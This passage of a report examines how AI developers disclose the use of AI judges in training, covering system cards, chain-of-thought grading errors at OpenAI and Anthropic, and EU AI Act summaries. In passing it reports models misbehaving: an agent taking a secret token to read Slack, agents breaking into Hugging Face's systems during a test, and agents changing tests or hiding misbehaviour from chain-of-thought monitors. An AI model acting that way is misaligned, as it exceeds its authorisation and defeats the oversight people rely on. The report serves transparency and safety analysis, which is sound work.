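The code filter unexpectedly lowered benchmark results at first, because the judge had removed too many answers to hard questions. Meta then revised the answers to some of the hardest questions until the judge accepted them. The judge therefore influenced what the training data said as well as which answers were kept. This brings it closer to a reward, though Meta still trained Llama 3 on the finished text and not on the score.

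Meta discloses that about 1.2 million of its 2.7 million synthetic coding examples came from the procedure for explanations and similar tasks, in which Llama judged its own output because running the code would reveal little. Meta ran and tested the code for roughly another million examples, because training the largest Llama 3 model on its own output had not helped and had sometimes made it worse.

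The paper addresses claim A specifically and identifies the judges as Llama 3 and its earlier versions. It does not support claim B, because people provided the preference labels. But it doesn't rule out claim B entirely, since Meta doesn't explain where the labels for its mathematical reward models came from.

### Llama 4 and Muse Spark

Meta's April 2025 blog post announcing Llama 4 describes the architecture in some detail, including the 128 specialised subnetworks in one model. Meta also changed post-training considerably, and Lockwood, in *llama 4*, quotes the new sequence as light fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light direct preference optimization. Online reinforcement learning requires a score for every new answer the model generates, so the source of the reward mattered more than it had for Llama 3.

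Meta's statement about judges concerns fine-tuning, the stage before reinforcement learning. In a passage that Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*, Meta writes that it used Llama models as a judge to remove "more than 50% of our data tagged as easy", then fine-tuned on the harder remainder. This could mean over half of all the data or over half of the easy part. Either way, the judge chose which examples the model would imitate. The passage also describes how Meta selected harder prompts for reinforcement learning, but not what scored the answers.

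*Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that unnamed Llama models judged which examples were "easiest to predict", and that Meta removed the easiest half, or 95% for Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. "Easiest to predict" suggests measuring how probable a model found the text, but Meta describes a judge that tagged examples as easy.

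Meta's next line, Muse Spark, has closed weights. *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article, lists its architecture, size, training data and training methods as undisclosed. It does report that Meta penalised the model for using too many reasoning tokens during reinforcement learning. Software can count tokens, so this part of the reward needs no judge, but the penalty makes sense only alongside another reward for good answers. Fortune (2026) quotes Meta's claim that its reinforcement learning now produces "smooth, predictable gains". Such gains could come from test suites, human preferences or an AI judge.

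Meta has meanwhile published more about safety, in new Safety & Preparedness Reports that it says cover risk assessments, test results, the reasons for releasing a model and its remaining limitations. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* finds "little propensity for reward hacking". That finding concerns the model's behaviour and doesn't identify the reward used to train it. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* describes several agents working together when the model answers a question, not during training.

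### What Meta's research can't establish

Little about Muse Spark's rewards is public. Meta's research on self-rewarding models and better judges, such as the study by Shen, Qiu and colleagues, is at most an implication about how the model was trained, unless a document connects the method to a named product.

The Llama 3 paper shows how often research reporting real success with a training method could still have been a poor guide to what Meta released. Meta tested PPO but left it out of the final pipeline. It also left rejection sampling out of the training for tool use because it saw no improvement on its benchmarks. The models with 8 and 70 billion parameters learned well from a stronger model's output, but the largest model gained nothing from training on its own output.

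### How disclosure changed

| Claim | Gemini 2.5 report | Gemini 3 Pro card | Llama 3 paper | Llama 4 announcement | Muse Spark announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: some AI judgement entered training | Specific | General: "critic feedback" | Specific: several filters | Specific: a filter for easy data | Silence |
| B: a judge's score served as reward or label | Specific: generative rewards and the Critic | General | Silence: people supplied the preferences | Silence | Silence |
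| C: the reward trained capability | General | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| D, identity: the judge was the model or a predecessor | Implication | Silence | Specific, but only for filters | General, but only for a filter: "Llama models" | Silence |
| D, share: the judge supplied a substantial share | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence |

Google disclosed more about judges with Gemini 2.5 than with the first Gemini models, then less with Gemini 3 Pro. The model cards for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash added nothing on training data. Meta disclosed less with each new model line, and its silence on claim B is more informative for some models than for others. For Llama 3, Meta describes where the preferences came from, so any undisclosed judge would have to be consistent with a detailed account of human labelling. Meta gives no such account for Muse Spark, so its silence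 there barely changes the odds that a judge supplied the reward.

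## What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose in system cards and incident reports

The clearest public evidence that OpenAI trains models on an AI judge's scores comes from a mistake the company reported in May 2026. Graders in reinforcement learning had been able to read the policy's written reasoning, which OpenAI had meant to hide from them. OpenAI's system cards, the safety-testing documents it publishes with new models, describe reinforcement learning in a standard paragraph that leaves out the source of the reward. Anthropic has reported similar mistakes, but the public descriptions are vaguer about whether a language model gave the scores.

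### OpenAI's standard training paragraph

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has dozens of charts on how the company's flagship model behaves, but only three short paragraphs on data and training. In the first, OpenAI writes that it trained Astra on diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. In the second, it explains that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The third is about comparing test scores between models.

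A model can learn to recognise its mistakes only if something identifies them as mistakes. OpenAI doesn't say in this section what identified Astra's mistakes, so the reward could have come from test suites, human preferences, AI judges or any mixture of them. The section doesn't cover claims B, C or D.

OpenAI used this description of reinforcement learning before Astra. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) includes the same description, in a training section less than a page long. An earlier version appears in the card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025.

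The versions differ slightly. In the o3 card, OpenAI credits "deliberative alignment", a method in which the model reasons about the company's safety policies when it receives a risky request. Because this is a safety method, it would not support claim C even if an AI judge supplied the reward for it. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI writes that safety classifiers help keep harmful material out of the training data. Such a classifier is probably a trained model, so the sentence is a general statement on claim A. Astra's training section has no equivalent statement. OpenAI probably still filters out harmful material, so the newer card is less informative.

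OpenAI has revised the Astra card since releasing it on 3 September 2026. The six entries in the change log, the last dated 29 September, cover the alignment tests, corrected health scores and appendices on related products. None concerns the training section.

### Grading in the rest of the Astra card

OpenAI also mentions grading in the card's overview, where it attributes part of Astra's better alignment to "our grading during reinforcement learning". So OpenAI graded attempts during training and improved how it did so, but the grader may have been a program, as it was in one of the card's sabotage tests, where software inspected simulated services and graded whether the attack had succeeded. The phrase therefore only implies claims A and B. It comes from a passage on keeping Astra within its authorised scope, so it is irrelevant to claim C.

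OpenAI also says that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. Fixed checks can catch some of these, such as an attempt to reach a blocked address, but others depend on what the user wanted. In a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. The same commands would have been acceptable with the user's permission, so distinguishing the two cases requires more than a rule based on commands alone; a language model that reads the whole conversation can do it. OpenAI had an automated monitor classify Astra's behaviour in this simulation of 54,218 tasks, so it has a judge that could identify such actions for penalties. It does not say that this monitor, or anything like it, supplied the penalties in training.

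OpenAI found Astra much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at following instructions to control its chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions such as alternating upper and lower case 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. The ability grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is investigating why. It writes that it is "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures".

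This statement denies only that the scores depended directly on the reasoning. It does not rule out AI judges. If anything, it suggests that some of the graders could assess prose, because a test suite runs the code and ignores the prose around it. The word "direct" also does not rule out indirect pressure, since rewarding a certain style of answer could change the style of the reasoning too, and "significant" does not rule out small amounts of pressure.

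In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reported that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Astra's greater control is therefore not evidence that graders saw its reasoning.

The Astra card also describes several other AI judges that OpenAI used to evaluate the model but not to train it. GPT-5.4 Thinking checked Astra's chains of thought for signs that it was reasoning about how OpenAI would grade it. GPT-5.6 Sol was given pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time.

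One of the evaluations has a weakness that would matter in training. On HealthBench, the clinical test that Gunjal and colleagues used as a source of training rewards, longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a related test of work that clinicians do, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell by

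(3,185 − 2,000) ÷ 500 × 1.47 ≈ 3.5 points

from 68.2 to 64.7. If a developer rewarded a policy with the same rubrics and made no such deduction, the policy could earn more by padding its answers. DeepSeek controlled for length in R1's preference pairs for this reason. OpenAI's explanation of the adjustment covers only evaluation, so an outsider can't tell whether its training graders have a similar correction.

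The card also describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI used in training to make Astra resist malicious instructions. GPT-Red is not itself a judge, but something had to decide whether each attack had worked. That could have been a fixed check or a language model, and either would have served safety more than capability.

### Models that supervised Astra's training

At the launch, OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The card's training section doesn't mention this. Axios paraphrases the claim and doesn't explain what "supervising" meant.

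If the statement referred to grading, it would be strong evidence for claim B and would bear on the share of reward in claim D. But the word "first" is hard to reconcile with that reading, because OpenAI had already used language models as graders for GPT-5.4 Thinking, released six months earlier. The statement could still be true if judges supplied a small part of the reward for that model and a large part for Astra. That would be a major change in how OpenAI trains its models, and it would be strange for a card this long to omit it.

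"Supervising" could also mean monitoring, which fits the card better. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then extended its automated monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, including training runs. The monitors alert people, who can stop the work, but an alert does not change the reward for an answer, so monitoring alone would not support claim B. Monitoring wasn't entirely new either, since OpenAI writes that it had already monitored many earlier reinforcement learning runs. But monitoring all of Astra's work with tools was a clear expansion, and a company might well call it the first significant role.

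The claim could also mean that models helped run the training. Axios reports it directly after describing OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs. On a cluster of that size, chips fail and training can become unstable, and a language model could monitor the measurements and suggest fixes. A rule about AI feedback would not cover this work, because the model would not be judging answers, though a rule against automated AI development might.

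Monitoring seems the most likely of these readings, though not by much. The claim is at most an implication of claims A and B, and OpenAI could settle the matter by saying whether any of those models' outputs entered Astra's reward.

### Graders that read the reasoning

Developers read chains of thought partly to catch misbehaviour. For example, a coding agent that can't fix a bug might write that it will change the tests instead. If a grader reads this and gives a low score, the agent can raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without writing down the plan, and training can reinforce both. A developer that wants to keep using the reasoning to catch misbehaviour therefore has to hide it from the graders and show them only the model's answers and actions.

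OpenAI built a system to detect when graders had seen a model's chain of thought. It ran the system on past training runs and found that this had happened in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models. OpenAI shared a draft of its account with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, which published *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The review describes the graders as "LLMs that read transcripts and produce scores which inform the reward".

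This settles claims A and B for the affected models. The definition is Redwood's rather than OpenAI's, but OpenAI's staff discussed the issues with Redwood in detail and changed their account in response to its criticisms, so a misunderstanding about something this basic is unlikely.

The review names two affected models, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that could see the reasoning scored 1.5% of the rollouts. This figure is a minimum for the share of training that used an AI judge, because it leaves out graders that worked as intended. Redwood could not tell whether the percentage referred to all of the model's reinforcement learning or only to the part in which the error occurred. In the second case, the minimum for all of the reinforcement learning would be lower.

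Redwood guesses that the training run may have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, and if the percentage applies to the whole run, the affected grader scored attempts containing about 150 billion tokens. OpenAI knows the true scale but treats it as commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore know the percentage but not the total, and they don't know how much the grader's score counted towards the reward.

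The review does not settle claim C because it does not describe the tasks or the grading criteria. The graders could have scored the quality of a report or checked whether an answer followed a safety policy. The review also does not identify the model behind the graders, so the identity half of claim D is also unsettled.

OpenAI's checks on the damage reveal a little about how the graders worked. The company compared a grader that saw the reasoning with one that didn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that didn't see the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. So OpenAI controlled at least these graders through written instructions, much as Google does with its Critic. Outsiders can read the grader prompts for DeepSeek's R1, and it would be useful to see OpenAI's as well.

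OpenAI also found that a score for monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. For GPT-5.4 Instant, it repeated a stage of training with a corrected grader and found no difference in the score. In principle, OpenAI could also repeat a stage with no AI judge and measure how much capability the judge contributed, a question no developer covered so far has answered in full. This would be very expensive for a flagship model, and OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking even to check the error.

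### How much of OpenAI's account Redwood could check

Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI that the error probably did little harm. It estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the affected models learned to hide concerning goals. It also writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

Some doubt remains because even a very small effect could matter. Two graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so the comparison couldn't detect a grader whose verdict changed because of the reasoning in 1% of cases. Redwood imagines a policy that mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a worse reward each time. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 15 attempts in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error.) With enough training, even this weak pressure might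 teach the policy to stop mentioning the goal, and the general monitorability score would barely change.

Redwood proposes a better measurement:

effect of the reasoning = average change in reward when the grader sees it ÷ standard deviation of rewards in training

If seeing the reasoning changes the reward by 0.003 on average, and rewards in training have a standard deviation of 0.3, the result is 0.003 / 0.3 = 0.01. The change is divided by the standard deviation because, as in GRPO, only differences between rewards affect training. A regulator could ask for a similar figure for the whole judge, comparing rewards with and without its score. That would be a closer measure of the share in claim D than the percentage of attempts that a judge scored.

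Redwood acknowledges in its review that much depends on trusting OpenAI. The company's account looks very reasonable if readers assume that the missing information would support it, but Redwood considers it "absolutely not convincing" if they assume that OpenAI selected the evidence to reassure them. For example, OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought the imagined case of the dangerous goal was unlikely but could not share the reason. Redwood could only report this, whereas a regulator with legal powers could demand the reason.

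The first draft lacked several facts that Redwood needed to evaluate the main claims. Redwood asked about them, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions before publication. This is a small example of how specific questions from someone who understands the training can lead a developer to disclose more.

The episode also shows that a developer may have used an AI judge even if the system card's description of training does not mention one. OpenAI published the GPT-5.4 Thinking card on 5 March 2026, after the training in question, and the card's paragraph on reinforcement learning does not mention graders.

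### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic had reported the same kind of error before OpenAI did. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects three cases, which Anthropic disclosed in three different documents:

| Model | Where Anthropic reported it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | A pilot risk report | The oversight signal had access to chains of thought, apparently because Anthropic had not decided clearly whether to prevent this |
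| Claude Opus 4.6 | The system card | A technical error exposed chains of thought in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview | An alignment risk update | A separate technical error exposed chains of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes |

The error behind the Mythos case also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research gives the 8% figure for all three models in its review of OpenAI's account, but only for Mythos Preview in its article on Anthropic.

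"Reward function" and "oversight signal" are broader terms than "grader". A reward function can be a program that compares two numbers, and exposing a chain of thought to it would usually have no effect. The exposure would be worth reporting mainly if the text could affect the reward. That could happen with an AI judge, but also with a scalar reward model trained on human preferences. Redwood treats the two companies' errors as the same kind of event and writes that Anthropic "accidentally graded" the reasoning. This makes an AI judge likely, but it is still only an implication for claim B on the five-grade scale.

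A reader's comment below Redwood Research's article offers a further clue to the purpose of the reward. It quotes a passage that places the error in training on operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The passage appears to come from Anthropic, but the commenter doesn't name the source. All three areas concern capability, so if an AI judge was part of the reward there, it was a capability reward, and claim C would follow as well. Office work is also the kind of task for which developers most need judges.

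Anthropic's 8% is an even weaker guide than OpenAI's 1.5% to how much of the reward came from a judge. It counts the episodes in which the reward function received the reasoning, but a fixed check may have determined the reward in some of them. In the other 92%, a judge may have scored the answer without seeing the reasoning. Anthropic's share of model-graded reward could therefore be well above or well below 8%.

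Redwood mainly criticizes Anthropic's procedures, and it proposes ways to catch such errors. One is to read the exact input to the reward function for 100 random samples. If 8% of samples have the fault, the chance of missing it in all 100 is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. For the earlier error, which affected fewer than 1 sample in 10,000, the same audit would miss the fault at least 99% of the time. An inspector could also read these inputs to check whether Anthropic used AI judges at all, since a prompt asking a language model to mark an answer is easy to tell apart from a unit test.

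Redwood also proposes changing the chain of thought, leaving the rest of the attempt the same, and checking whether the reward changes. It says the test would work even if the reward function's output varied somewhat between runs. A language model's output often varies this way, while the result of a comparison with a known answer doesn't. This is only a hint that Redwood expected to find language models producing rewards at Anthropic, since it warns that its account of what went wrong there is speculation.

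In the article, Redwood praises OpenAI for apparently managing to keep its training from acting on chains of thought. The evidence seemed good at the time, because OpenAI's models wrote quite willingly about intending to misbehave, and Redwood had heard that staff were working hard on the problem. OpenAI later published its own account of the affected graders. Specialists with contacts inside the company had missed an error that a search of the training records revealed.

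### OpenAI's advice on graders

In September 2026, OpenAI published industry-wide guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It compares this documentation to the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which are organised, evidence-backed arguments about the level of risk. OpenAI says it is still working towards such cases.

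The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend tuning graders to penalise models for exploiting flaws in a test environment, and withholding models' step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. These recommendations don't establish that OpenAI's own graders never see the reasoning, and the GPT-5.4 episode shows that a company can intend to withhold it and fail.

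OpenAI's advice to hide a model's reasoning from graders treats automated graders as an ordinary part of frontier training. Hiding the reasoning matters little if the grader can't read it, so OpenAI must mainly have language models in mind. For any particular OpenAI model, claim B implies this. The company also suggests using AI agents, along with manual review, to clean up training datasets. If it follows its own advice, that would support claim A.

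Another recommendation is to store transcripts of agents' work where nobody can alter them. OpenAI wants this for investigating incidents, but the transcripts could also help show how a developer trained a model if each one includes the score and its source. The Indian Express mentions only the agents' transcripts, and a grader's verdicts may be stored separately.

### What the errors settle

For OpenAI, the incident accounts are much better evidence than the routine training sections. The next table lists grades for both, and for Redwood's article on Anthropic.

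| Claim | GPT-5.4 Thinking card, training section | GPT-6 Astra card | OpenAI's grading error, as Redwood describes it | Anthropic's errors, as Redwood describes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: some AI judgement entered training | General: safety classifiers | Implication | Specific | Implication |
| B: a judge's score served as reward or label | Silence | Implication: "grading during reinforcement learning" | Specific: language models' scores informed the reward | Implication |
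| C: the reward trained capability | Silence | Silence | Silence | Implication: office, computer and science tasks |
| D, identity: the judge was the model or a predecessor | Silence | Silence | Silence | Silence |
| D, share: the judge supplied a substantial share | Silence | Silence | A minimum only: about 1.5% of attempts | Silence |

The errors alone don't settle any of the four claims about Anthropic. Its 2022 work on harmlessness is stronger evidence that it has used AI feedback. The errors suggest that its recent models may also have learned office and computer skills from an AI judge.

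Regulators can't rely on disclosures of this kind, because these errors were informative partly by luck. They concerned what a grader could see, so the companies had to mention that there was a grader. A judge that works as intended produces no incident to report, however much of the reward it supplies. OpenAI and Anthropic could also decide how much to publish about the errors, and both described the effect on safety in more detail than the reward itself.

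An outside assessment now under way at OpenAI could add to what the company has disclosed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. It plans to report on training incentives, including whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers' intentions. That is hard to establish without knowing what assigned the rewards, and OpenAI has promised Apollo access to relevant training data and records of interventions in training.

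Apollo's question is narrower than claims C and D, and Apollo could answer it without publishing a list of graders. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

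## What the law makes developers disclose

Of the laws covered here, the EU's AI Act comes closest to making a developer disclose its use of an AI judge. A company that offers a general-purpose AI model such as Claude or Gemini in the EU must publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also keep a more detailed technical file, which is not public. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, can ask for that file and for further information.

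| Document or power | Who sees the result | What could reveal an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary, Article 53(1)(d) | Everyone | Whether AI-generated data trained the model, and which models produced it |
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Training methods and what the model is designed to optimise for |
| Requests for information, Article 91 | The Commission | Anything it needs to assess compliance |
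| Evaluations, Article 92 | The Commission and experts it appoints | The model itself, possibly with source code |

### AI feedback in the public template

Developers must write the public summary on a standard form, which the European Commission issued with guidance in July 2025. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary covers data from every stage of training, including post-training and alignment. The duty also applies to open-weight models.

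The Commission wanted to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Developers therefore give the amount of training data only in broad ranges (the highest for text is more than 10 trillion tokens) and don't have to disclose the mix of sources. Even a perfect summary would not include the judge's share of the reward, which is the second half of claim D.

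The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they had already placed on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Llama 3, R1, Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and Kimi K2 all came out before the duty took effect. Most of the models whose judges have been publicly described in detail may therefore have no summary for some time.

Section 2.5 of the template covers synthetic data, meaning data created for "training the model directly on the outputs of another AI model". The Commission's two examples are distillation and "model alignment (e.g. AI feedback through reinforcement learning)". The developer ticks yes or no and states whether the data were text, images or something else. The developer also names any models on the market that produced the data and gives some information about any others.

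A judge's score may not belong here. The judge may return only a number, which the developer can delete after using it to update the model. A developer could argue that the number is not "content", the Act's word, and that it therefore created no synthetic data.

The Commission's wording makes that argument hard to defend. AI feedback in reinforcement learning is usually scores or preferences, so it would be a strange example to choose if only AI-written text counted. The Commission evidently treats people's feedback as data too, since it lists "human generated data through reinforcement learning" under section 2.6, which covers other sources. The better reading is that a developer must tick yes if another model's scores served as the reward. But the Commission does not explicitly mention scores or rewards, and a company's lawyers could reasonably ask it to clarify.

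The next table applies the wording of section 2.5 to arrangements that developers have described, whether or not a summary is due yet.

| Arrangement | Example | Must the developer report it in section 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Another model scores the policy's answers | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen3 | Yes, on the better reading |
| Another model labels pairs of answers | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Yes, and more clearly, because the labels are stored data |
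| The policy scores its own answers | DeepSeek-V4 | Unclear |
| A model filters the training data | Llama 3 | Probably not |
| A student learns from a teacher that a judge trained | DeepSeek-V4 and its specialists | The teacher yes, the teacher's judge no |

The words "another AI model" may not cover self-judging. If the same weights write and grade the answers, as in V4, a developer can say that no other model was involved. This matters because self-judging is central to claim D. The argument would be weaker if the developer kept a separate copy of the policy as its judge.

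Filters fall outside section 2.5 because the Commission excludes the use of AI "to clean or enrich data", such as adding text descriptions to images. It would be hard to extend this exclusion to preference labels, because the policy learns directly from them, though a developer might argue that they enrich existing answers by adding information. Section 3.2, on removing illegal content, also leaves out data selection meant to improve capability, so Llama 3's quality filters would not have to appear there either.

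A developer could also make the weak argument that capability rewards are excluded because the Commission mentions AI feedback as an example of alignment. The Commission introduces its examples with "in particular" and "e.g.", so they don't limit the definition.

If the teacher is on the market, the student's developer must name it and link to its own summary. If the teacher is not on the market, such as an internal specialist model, the developer must describe its training data only as far as needed to let people exercise their rights or to stop developers from evading other parts of the form. A reader therefore has little chance of tracing a judge's influence through an unreleased teacher.

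Even if a developer complies fully, an assessor can't tell from a "yes" whether another model wrote millions of practice questions or graded answers to them. If the developer names four models in section 2.5, she can't tell which of them wrote text and which acted as judges. A clear "no" would be more useful. On the better reading, it would mean that no other model supplied any reward or preference labels, and the Commission could fine the developer if that were false.

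### Claude Opus 5, field by field

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July 2026, the day Anthropic placed the model on the EU market. It follows the Commission's template closely.

| Field | Anthropic's entry | Relevance to an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 Model dependencies | Not applicable | None, because the field covers only models that the developer modified to make this one |
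| 1.3 Types of content | Includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" | Preferences shaped training, but their source is missing |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Common Crawl, and datasets from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face | Some could contain labels written by AI |
| 2.2 Private datasets | Licensed data, and other third-party data from "diverse domains" | Could include preferences that Anthropic bought |
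| 2.3 Crawled data | Text and images that ClaudeBot collected from March 2024 to July 2026 | None |
| 2.4 User data | Chats, coding sessions and feedback buttons, where permitted, and possibly employees' use of internal models | A possible human source of preferences |
| 2.5 Synthetic data | Yes: text and images from language, vision-language and speech-to-text models | Could include AI feedback |
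| 2.6 Other sources | Yes: physical texts that Anthropic acquired | No mention of human labelling |
| 3.2 Illegal content | "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" | Scores for removing data, not for rewarding answers |

The entry on preference data is the most informative. It appears under both text and images, and it shows that Anthropic used preferences in reinforcement learning. Anthropic doesn't say whether a language model supplied any of those preferences, but if one did, claim B would follow.

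In section 2.6, the Commission asks developers to list any data they paid people to label and any human-generated data from reinforcement learning. Anthropic mentions only physical texts there. Taken literally, this means the preferences came from somewhere else, perhaps users, outside suppliers or AI models, though the omission is only weak evidence.

This deserves little weight, because Anthropic didn't fill in the form precisely enough. In section 2.5, the Commission asks for the name of each marketed model that produced synthetic data, with a link to its summary, but Anthropic gives only types of model. It adds that some of the data came from Anthropic models "not available on the market", so at least one unreleased Anthropic model helped to train Opus 5, though not necessarily as a judge.

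On the five-grade scale, the summary only implies claims A and B, and it does not mention claims C and D. The missing model names are the most obvious detail for a regulator to request, since Anthropic could supply them without revealing how it designs its rewards.

### The Dublin assessment

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin have graded many of these summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, divide the template into seven sections, add an eighth for the document as a whole, and set 242 checks. An evaluator scores each check:

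- 1 if the information is sufficient
- 0.5 if it is partly sufficient
- 0 if it is missing or doesn't meet the requirement

The evaluator then multiplies the score by a weight for the item's importance, and a second researcher reviews the work. The researchers average these scores into two letter grades. The transparency grade combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade combines accessibility and comprehension, and reflects whether people could act on the information. The researchers count optional fields as compulsory to reward companies that volunteer more information.

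Synthetic and other data account for 28 of the 242 checks, so a summary can do badly there and still get a good overall grade. The section scores are therefore more useful than the final grade to someone looking for AI feedback. Hugging Face's summary for its small model SmolLM3-3B left out one of the fields in section 2.5 and put the information in the next one. It scored 0% for usefulness in that section, but 86% and a B+ overall. The unweighted average of the published section scores is about 70%, so the overall score must use a weighting that the paper doesn't fully explain.

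The grades also measure the quality of a document rather than its truth. A developer that clearly but wrongly denied using synthetic data could get a good grade, because the researchers have no training records to check the answer against.

The large developers were slow to publish summaries of their training data. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models with only short descriptions of that data. OpenAI's description for GPT-5 mentioned information from "human trainers and researchers" but none from AI models, while Google's description for Gemini 3 Pro listed AI-generated synthetic data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported that leading developers still had not published summaries in March 2026.

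That changed as enforcement approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, reported 39 summaries, 38 of which the Dublin team had evaluated. The team thought another 20 models should have had one. The typical grade was C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The team also found unclear language about synthetic data, although the template has specific fields for it. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer for which the team could find a summary.

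The totals had roughly doubled by 2 December. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the team's running list, included 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models without a summary. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance now had summaries on the list, as MiniMax already did, but Alibaba and Moonshot had none there.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
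| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

DeepSeek-V4 is near the bottom of the full list, even though DeepSeek's technical report on it is among the most specific public accounts of an AI judge. Much of the Dublin grade depends on things like web crawlers, licensed data and how easy the graded document is to find, so it is a poor guide to how open a developer is about its rewards.

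The models without summaries include Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. The error that exposed chains of thought to Anthropic's reward function affected both Claude models. A missing summary isn't always a breach, because the Commission lets one summary cover several models if the content would be identical. The team calls its analysis preliminary and had trouble working out which models some summaries covered.

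### The file that only authorities see

Developers have much less room to avoid the subject in the technical file. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a standard form that they can use to meet the Act's documentation requirements, including those in Annex XI. Signing the code is voluntary, and Blankvoort and colleagues note that xAI did not sign the chapter containing the form. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way, with an exception for some open-source models.

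The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has several fields where a judge could appear:

- **Training process.** The developer describes the main stages, its training methods, the key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for", in about 400 words.
- **Decision rationale.** It explains how and why it made those choices, in about 200 words.
- **How it obtained and selected data.** It describes the methods and resources it used to annotate data, and the models and methods that generated synthetic data, in about 300 words.
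- **Data curation.** It describes how it processed the data, such as by filtering, in about 300 words.

A description of what the model is designed to optimise for is incomplete if it omits an AI judge that supplies most of the reward. The annotation field covers preference labels written by AI, and the curation field covers filters, which the public summary leaves out.

The Commission's sample answer for the training process describes a model post-trained on "a dataset of human preferences", so it gives the source of the preferences. A developer following that example could describe V4 in one sentence, "We trained specialists by reinforcement learning, used the policy itself to score their answers to open-ended tasks against rubrics, and then combined the specialists by distillation." That sentence is specific about claims A and B and the identity half of claim D, and it takes up less than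 a tenth of the recommended length.

The form doesn't guarantee such an answer. "We post-trained the model with reinforcement learning to make it more helpful" also describes a method and a goal. The Commission doesn't ask on the form what proportion of the reward came from AI, and because it asks for a "general description", a developer has some cover for leaving the proportion out.

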